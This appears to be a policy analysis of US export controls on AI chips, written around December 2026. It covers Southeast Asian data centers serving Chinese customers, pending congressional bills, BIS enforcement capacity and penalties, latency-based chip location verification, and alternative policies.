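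Banks may enforce the rule more strictly than chip sellers do. A server maker gets paid when the servers ship, but a bank waits years to be repaid and could lose its money if the US refuses a license. Manoj Purush, a lawyer at Reed Smith in Singapore, told Reuters that lenders may release money for chips only after the borrower shows a US license. He also expects data center operators to require customers to report changes in ownership and to ask them who will use the compute. Citigroup and JPMorgan have reportedly added export-control terms to a loan for Bridge, a former supplier to Megaspeed (Dina, 2026, *US banks add chip-curbs clause to Bain data centre loan*).

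Chinese banks could replace some of the lenders that withdraw. Garcia Herrero writes that 15 Chinese banks pledged $18.9 billion toward a ByteDance loan that reportedly finances data centers in Southeast Asia. But a Chinese bank can't supply the missing license, so a data center it financed would still lack the newest American chips.

How much business the region could lose depends on how much of it serves China. Garcia Herrero puts the China-linked share of data center capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia at 32%, based on known owners and tenants. If every unknown tenant were Chinese, the share would be 63%. The range is wide because people outside the industry know little about who uses these data centers, which is one reason BIS wants operators to find out.

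A former manager of a Malaysian data center project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen." He said operators may have ordered far more electricity than they needed, with half of it reserved for Chinese clients. His estimate is close to a worst case, because some of that capacity might never have been built anyway and other customers may take over part of the rest.

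### Would other countries turn to Huawei?

Jensen Huang told the Senate in December that the US is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. According to this argument, strict rules push other countries toward Huawei, their developers learn to write software for Huawei's chips, and the US loses sales and influence. Huang also wants the US to get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country, so he is not asking for unlimited exports.

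Parts of the Trump administration have made similar arguments. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales this way, and the administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule partly because it had offended other countries. Even the November rule partly reflects this thinking, since it exempts American companies from the license requirement for the five named countries.

The argument has not had a clean test in a third country. The Diffusion Rule's caps never took effect, and the November rule is only a few weeks old. The closest test is in the Gulf, where the US has required licenses for AI chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since 2023. Huawei had little success selling chips there, but American pressure was one reason, so this doesn't show what the two countries would have chosen without it.

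China turned to Huawei after losing access to Nvidia, but it already wanted its own chips. Malaysia has no such reason to prefer Huawei and would probably care more about price and performance.

Huawei also has few chips to spare. Garcia Herrero cites IFP's estimate that China rents 23% of its compute abroad, and data showing that two-thirds of this comes from Southeast Asia. With IFP's total of 4.6 million H100-equivalents for China, the region's share would be:

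4.6 million × 0.23 × 2/3 ≈ 700,000

Replacing that would take about 80% of the computing power of all the AI chips Huawei was due to make in 2026. Chinese developers already want more of those chips than Huawei can deliver, and most would rather install them in China, where the US can't inspect them. AI chips also compete with phone and car chips for production capacity at SMIC's factories.

Switching to Chinese chips would also be expensive for data centers. By Garcia Herrero's figures, Huawei's Ascend 950DT and Cambricon's Siyuan 590 perform 55% to 75% below the H100. An operator would need roughly two to four of them to replace one H100, plus the buildings and electricity to run them. Most countries therefore won't have a realistic Chinese alternative for large AI data centers for the next year or two. This could change by 2030 if Huawei's output grows as fast as the more optimistic forecasts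 predict.

Huang's argument is more convincing for chips that other countries use themselves than for chips they rent to China. Indonesia's Zankore is a joint project of Nvidia, Nokia and the telecom company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison. If its customers turn out to be mostly Indonesian, a long delay in approving it would deprive the US of a showcase for its technology without denying China much. BIS could avoid much of this damage by approving such projects quickly.

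### Do other countries want American chips enough to accept conditions?

Supporters of stricter rules can answer Huang by pointing to November, when Singapore offered inspections and Malaysia told its companies to comply within two days. Anwar said "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to develop its semiconductor and electronics industries. The US was the largest foreign investor in Malaysia in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit, ahead of China and Singapore with about 38 billion each.

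These reactions are good evidence that other countries won't abandon American chips over a license requirement, but weaker evidence that they will enforce it. Malaysia has required permits to export AI chips since 2025, and its officers have seized several shipments, but the suspicious trade that Nanos and colleagues found still grew in 2026. Telling data centers to drop seven blacklisted companies is also much easier than turning away a large Chinese tenant that has broken no Malaysian law.

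So far the rule has threatened projects but permanently stopped few of them. Governments may become less cooperative if BIS refuses licenses for data centers they consider important, or takes so long that banks cancel the loans. An operator could then lose its customer and still have to pay for electricity, construction and interest. Complaints about the Diffusion Rule suggest governments object most when they think the US is ranking them below their neighbors. A country that gets its licenses quickly would have less reason to complain.

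### China's response to the November rule

The day after BIS released the rule, China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and promised to protect China's interests, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the US insisted on "going its own way," but also called for the two sides to settle their differences through talks, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

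China's threat was conditional, which left room for a deal. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* that it came days before Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were due to meet. China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed. If China treats the rule as a breach of the trade truce, it can present its own restrictions as a response rather than a new attack.

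China's strongest response is probably to restrict exports of rare earths, which American factories need for magnets. It dominates the supply and can restrict exports much faster than other countries can open new mines and processing plants. It used this power twice in 2025, and both times the US gave up a chip control, first the one on the H20 chip and then the Affiliates Rule.

Retaliation would add to the economic damage from stricter rules. The estimates of Nvidia's lost sales don't include losses in other industries, such as those of a car factory that has to stop because it can't get magnets. China could also stop buying the ordinary American chips that are still legal to sell there. ITIF's $77 billion scenario gives a rough idea of the scale, but China needs many of those chips, so it would hurt its own manufacturers too.

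A rare earth cutoff would also hurt China, because its mining and processing companies would lose sales and foreign buyers would have more reason to pay for supplies from elsewhere. The threat is therefore most useful if China rarely has to carry it out.

### How fear of retaliation affects US decisions

Fear of retaliation may have affected the Megaspeed enforcement case as well as general policy. President Trump has suggested that Lutnick delayed action on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, Megaspeed kept its access to American chips for longer.

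But the US does not always back down. BIS released the November rule just before Trump was due to meet Xi, when it was most likely to cause trouble, and the Commerce Department blacklisted Megaspeed a week later. By then, the scandal around Jensen Huang had made inaction politically damaging.

The trade truce ends on January 10, 2027, according to Garcia Herrero. That is nine days before the deadline for companies to comment on the rule, and more than five weeks before data centers that already serve Chinese companies need licenses. The US could therefore offer China concessions before the rule has its full effect.

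The US could loosen its chip controls as part of a deal without repealing any rules, because BIS reviews license applications case by case and could approve more of them. Outsiders might not notice for months, since the rule would look as strict as before. China could similarly speed up or slow down its export licenses for rare earths during the talks.

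## Further restrictions, their enforcement and the alternatives

Congress is trying to make such quiet concessions harder. On December 8, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text of the annual defense bill for fiscal year 2027, which includes three bills on chip exports. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Congress is on track to pass them within days. As of December 9, both chambers still had to vote on the text, and President Trump would then have to sign it.

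### The four bills

| Bill | Main effect | Status on December 9, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bars sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months | In the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Makes companies track AI chips that they ship abroad | In the defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Pushes allies to sell China fewer chipmaking machines | In the defense bill, in a softened form |
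| Remote Access Security Act | Treats remote access to chips as an export | Passed the House in January; not one of the three bills |

**The AI OVERWATCH Act** would mostly write existing policy into law. BIS already refuses to license Blackwell sales to China, but it could reverse that policy at any time. The bill would prevent a reversal until about mid-2028.

The bill would still allow sales of weaker chips such as the H200, under conditions. Its sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says in a statement in WBIW's *Banks secures inclusion of his Overwatch Act in NDAA* (2026) that the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that a sale won't reduce American supply or give unauthorized users remote access. The department could not issue blanket approvals. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), quotes a clause that caps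 shipments to China at 50% of those to American customers, the same limit as in the H200 rule of January 2026. FDD Action (2026) supports the bill partly because it puts American orders ahead of Chinese ones.

Congress would also get 30 days to block a license, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025) explains that the idea comes from arms sales. Congress can pass a resolution to stop an arms sale, but the president can veto the resolution, and none has ever stopped a sale. If chip licenses work the same way, notice to Congress will probably matter more than the power to block, because the administration could no longer approve more sales without Congress knowing.

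The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) was tougher when Banks introduced it in April. It would have canceled every existing license for AI chips going to Chinese companies. It would also have banned sales to them of any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more that first went on the market after January 1, 2026, even if the chip was weaker than an H200. The ban would have made it much harder for Nvidia to design another special chip for China. Banks's summary of the final version mentions neither measure.

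**The Chip Security Act** would direct the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring" for AI chips abroad, in Faisal's words. The choice matters because a location check measures where a chip is, while an inventory may record only where its owner says it is.

**The MATCH Act** mainly targets ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron. The Netherlands and Japan would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones. McGuire expects the act to ban all exports of ASML's immersion machines to China. These machines print circuits through a thin layer of water, and SMIC uses such machines to make Huawei's chips.

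Negotiators have softened the bill. An earlier draft prohibited ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but the company would now be able to do so with US permission. McGuire told Shepardson and Freifeld (2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*) that the final text still bans the use of American technology in several important tools that China can buy today.

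**The Remote Access Security Act** may matter less than it did in January. McGuire says the defense bill would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access. BIS did that in November on its own authority, but critics question whether it has that authority. A law would settle most of that dispute and prevent the government from dropping the requirement in trade talks. It is unclear whether the new provision would also cover data centers inside the United States, as the Remote Access Security Act would.

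A similar bill by Banks, the GAIN AI Act, came this close to passing in 2025, but Nvidia, with White House support, got Congress to remove it from the defense package. This year the Megaspeed scandal has weakened Nvidia's position. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent the three bills needed, gave it just before Jensen Huang testified on December 3.

The three measures still have opponents. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, asked for a defense bill that does not harm the chip industry. China's government called the measures a threat to global supply chains when they entered the defense bill in July (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026).

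### Whether BIS can enforce its rules

BIS is small for the job. Congress gave it about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. At its latest quarterly rate, Nvidia takes in that much revenue in under five hours. In 2025 BIS had fewer than 600 employees, who handle controls on everything from machine tools to aircraft parts as well as AI chips.

The staff shortage is worst abroad. The Center for a New American Security reported in 2023 that a single BIS export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. One person can't inspect hundreds of data centers, let alone return to check whether the chips are still there.

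More rules also mean more license applications. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands were stuck at BIS, the worst backlog in more than 30 years. The November rule adds applications from five countries and from data centers elsewhere that serve Chinese customers. If BIS can't process them, honest operators will have to wait for chips, but smugglers won't, because they don't apply for licenses.

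BIS therefore depends on sellers to judge their customers. A restricted chip may pass from Nvidia to a server maker, then to a reseller and a data center, and each company usually checks only its own customer. According to McGuire, Huang told senators he could not be held accountable for which companies his customers sold to. Several checks along the chain also provide less protection than they might seem to, because a front company can show everyone the same false contract.

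Sellers are more willing to refuse a suspicious buyer when demand is strong. Turning one down costs Nvidia almost nothing while it has a waiting list, but much more when demand is weak. Relying on sellers to screen buyers should therefore work best during a shortage, as in 2026, and worst in a slump.

### Penalties so far

For each violation, BIS can fine a company about $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. Prosecutors can also seek up to 20 years in prison for people who break the rules willfully. The government's announcements of three large corporate settlements show how the fines have grown relative to the sales:

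| Company and year | Goods and buyer | Sales | Penalty | Penalty as a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate, 2023 | Hard drives for Huawei | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 27% |
| Cadence, 2025 | Chip design tools for a Chinese military university | $45 million | $140 million | about 310% |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Chipmaking machines for SMIC | $126 million | $252 million | 200% |

Whether such fines deter a company depends on its chance of being caught:

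expected fine = chance of being caught × fine

Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about 25% of chip smuggling. At that rate, a fine like Seagate's would cost a company 7% of its illegal sales on average, which a profitable seller could treat as a business expense. A fine like Applied Materials' would cost 50%, far more than a server maker earns on a typical sale but less than Nvidia's gross margin. The true expected cost is lower in both cases because BIS doesn't fine everyone journalists expose.

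None of the three settlements involved AI chips. In chip smuggling cases, the government has mostly prosecuted individuals and small companies. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme involving at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty in the Super Micro case ten months later. A federal indictment now alleges that Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia technology to China, according to The Business Times. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

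The threat of prison may deter a broker more than a fine deters a large company. But penalties usually come late. BIS fined Applied Materials in 2026 for shipments it made in 2021 and 2022. A Chinese developer with smuggled chips could train several generations of models in that time, so a penalty is of little use unless it deters future sellers.

### Checking where a chip is

A location check could tell BIS much sooner that something is wrong. The method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light. Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, proposed it in *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024). It works roughly like this:

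1. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, which proves that this particular chip is answering.
3. The chip sends the signed number back.
4. The server measures how long the answer took and calculates how far away the chip can be.
5. Other servers do the same, and the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

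In an optical cable, a signal travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so the calculation is:

maximum distance = 200 km × (reply time − signing time) ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets an answer after 8 milliseconds, and the chip needs at least 2 milliseconds to sign it. The chip must then be within 600 kilometers of the server. It could be in a data center in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, because a reply from there would take at least 28 milliseconds. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in air, 300 kilometers per millisecond, in case the owner has a radio link. That widens the radius to 900 kilometers, which still rules out Shenzhen.

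The owner can make a chip's answer slower but not faster, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass for one in Kuala Lumpur. A computer left in Malaysia can't answer in the chip's place because it lacks the secret key, and forwarding the number to Shenzhen would take too long. To beat the check, a smuggler would have to extract the key or break into the trusted servers.

A slow answer proves little, however, because internet cables rarely run straight and busy equipment along the way delays signals. Each extra millisecond adds 100 kilometers to the circle's radius, so inspectors would repeat the test and keep the fastest result. Even then, the method usually identifies a region or a country, not a building.

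That is precise enough for Malaysia or Indonesia, but not always for Vietnam. Hanoi is about 150 kilometers from the Chinese border, so a 600-kilometer circle around it includes the large Chinese city of Nanning. To tell Hanoi from Nanning, the server would have to be close to the data center and get an answer within a millisecond or two of travel time.

A location check also can't show who is using a chip. A data center in Johor that rents all its chips to a developer in Beijing would pass every time. Location checks help against smuggling, but BIS needs customer records to detect an unlicensed rental.

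### Objections to location checks

Regular checks raise a privacy concern because they show where a customer keeps its chips and whether they are switched on, which a company or an allied government may want to keep secret. The delay measurement itself reveals little, because it needs no access to the customer's data and only places the chip within a circle hundreds of kilometers wide. The seller usually knows the delivery address anyway. Software that also records how hard each chip is working would reveal much more.

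The security objection is that hackers might exploit any system that communicates with millions of chips. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors and argued that a remote off switch would endanger every customer. This is a strong argument against an off switch, but a chip can answer a location check without one. The main risk would then be that hackers learn where the chips are or cause false alarms.

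Nvidia could also lose sales if buyers prefer chips that nobody tracks. The Chip Security Act would apply to AMD and other American companies as well, so those buyers would have to turn to Huawei, which can't fill its existing orders. This objection may be stronger in a few years. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports the bill, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged."

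False alarms could be a bigger practical problem. Suppose American companies have three million tracked chips abroad and 1% of them are not reporting at any time because of repairs, power cuts or installation delays. BIS would have to account for 30,000 chips, or about 3,750 servers of eight chips each. Most would have innocent explanations, and a bureau with fewer than 600 employees could visit only a small share of the sites.

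BIS could still concentrate on buyers with an unusually large number of chips that don't respond to tracking checks. When thousands of chips from one order never respond, BIS can start investigating with the buyer's name and address. Such tracking wouldn't stop a smuggled chip from working, but it would make the first buyer much easier to catch.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built its own optional tool for tracking its chips, starting with Blackwell. The tool estimates a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. It seems to have developed into Fleet Intelligence, the software that Huang presented to the Senate a year later as a way to "detect and prevent chip smuggling."

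On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require its "neocloud" customers outside the United States to use the software, according to Faisal. Neoclouds are cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. US government auditors could use the software to track the chips.

If an operator is honest, Fleet Intelligence can produce a nearly live list of which chips are running and roughly where they are. Such a list might have resolved the dispute over Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips within days. It would also show when a large group of chips stops reporting.

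The software can't locate a chip that is in a warehouse, switched off or cut off from the internet. Many of the chips that already reached China left before the requirement, and their owners have no reason to install the software. A front company that orders servers through a reseller and claims to need them for its own business might not count as a neocloud customer. Like any location check, the software also can't identify the real customer behind a rental.

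Nvidia runs the system and loses money when the system exposes a large customer. BIS would learn more from a system that reported to the government directly or let an independent auditor examine the raw data. Still, Nvidia now requires some customers to accept tracking, which weakens the argument that tracking would drive customers away.

### The alternatives

Supporters of stricter rules have to show that they are better than other ways to protect American security, as well as better than doing nothing. Four alternatives come up often:

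| Alternative | Effect on security | Cost to the US | Can the US reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforce existing rules and add none | Less smuggling, but legal gaps remain | Low | Yes, easily |
| Let Chinese companies rent only from US cloud companies | China gets more compute, but the US sees who uses it | Low; cloud companies earn more | Yes, except for models already trained |
| Sell older chips for a fee | China gets more compute that the US can't cut off | Lowest; sales and fees bring in money | Only for future sales |
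| Control machines and memory, not chips | Little effect now, possibly a large one by 2030 | Moderate, much of it borne by allies | Yes, but China may have built replacements |

The square-root rule for compute and research speed allows a rough comparison of some of these effects, but the comparison is only as reliable as that rule and the estimates of China's compute.

**Enforcing existing rules** appeals to people like Tiahrt, who don't want Congress to burden the chip industry further. Smuggling is already a crime, so a better-funded BIS could reduce it without new rules. Doubling the bureau's budget would cost about $235 million a year, less than 1% of the highest estimate of Nvidia's lost sales to China.

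The benefit might be modest too. If better enforcement had stopped half of the 480,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI thinks smugglers moved in 2025, China would have about 5% less compute. That would slow its research by less than 3%, or about ten days per year. The main weakness of this option is that enforcement can't stop legal transactions, such as sales and rentals to Chinese companies inside the United States.

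**Renting only from US cloud companies** has its best theoretical defense in *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Lennart Heim, Tim Fist, Janet Egan and colleagues. The paper argues that cloud companies can keep records of large customers, verify what they do and cut off those who break the rules. It is about regulating AI in general, not a deal with China, but the same powers would make Chinese developers easier to oversee if they rented from an American cloud company than if they rented from an operator in Johor.

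The US already has part of this policy by default, because the November rule limits rentals abroad but not in American data centers. As a long-term policy, it would give up much of what strict enforcement could achieve. Ending all the rentals that IFP expected for late 2027 would reduce China's compute from 8.8 million to 6 million H100-equivalents and slow its research by about 17%, or two months per year. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the US likewise has a much smaller lead in compute under a rental deal than under strict enforcement.

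The other weakness is that a cutoff can't take back a model that has already been trained. American cloud companies would also have to report suspicious customers who pay them well, so the government would need its own access to the companies' records. China might not accept depending on American cloud companies for long.

The best-known argument for **selling older chips** is Commerce Secretary Lutnick's, that Chinese developers will keep using American technology if they can buy it. The US also collects a 25% fee on each sale, which would bring in $3.75 billion if Nvidia sold China 500,000 H200s at $30,000 each. Those chips would add 11% to IFP's figure for China's compute and speed up China's research by about 5%, or two-thirds of a month per year.

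A few billion dollars and some influence over Chinese software may not justify that, because the US can't take the chips back if relations worsen, and Beijing's limits on imports leave the US less influence to gain than Lutnick suggests. Faisal reports that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under its licenses.

The fourth option is to **control chipmaking machines and memory** and leave chip sales alone. This would limit Huawei's production without sending Nvidia's customers to Huawei. Representative Michael Baumgartner argues for controlling the machines, saying that the MATCH Act would keep the most advanced chipmaking equipment out of China, but he doesn't propose freeing chip sales in return.

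Much of the cost would fall on other countries. ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, and the MATCH Act would put some of that at risk. The act would also strain US relations with the Netherlands and Japan, whose help the US needs. The 150 days that it gives those countries to adjust would let Chinese factories order machines and spare parts early, as Chinese companies did with high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 controls.

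Timing is the bigger weakness. Machine controls don't affect the chips that Chinese companies rent or smuggle today, and smuggled memory already helps Huawei get around the existing memory controls. A restriction on what SMIC can build in 2030 will come too late if the next two years decide the AI race, but machine controls could matter more than any other option if the race lasts longer. The defense bill includes both machine and chip controls, so Congress doesn't have to choose between them.

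The bill would be harder to reverse than anything BIS has done so far. If it became law, the president could not offer Blackwell chips in the next round of trade talks, and China would have less to gain by threatening to cut off rare earths again. But the president would also have less to offer in return for an agreement on AI safety, and until the ban expired would have to bargain with H200 licenses, approvals for rentals or something other than chips.
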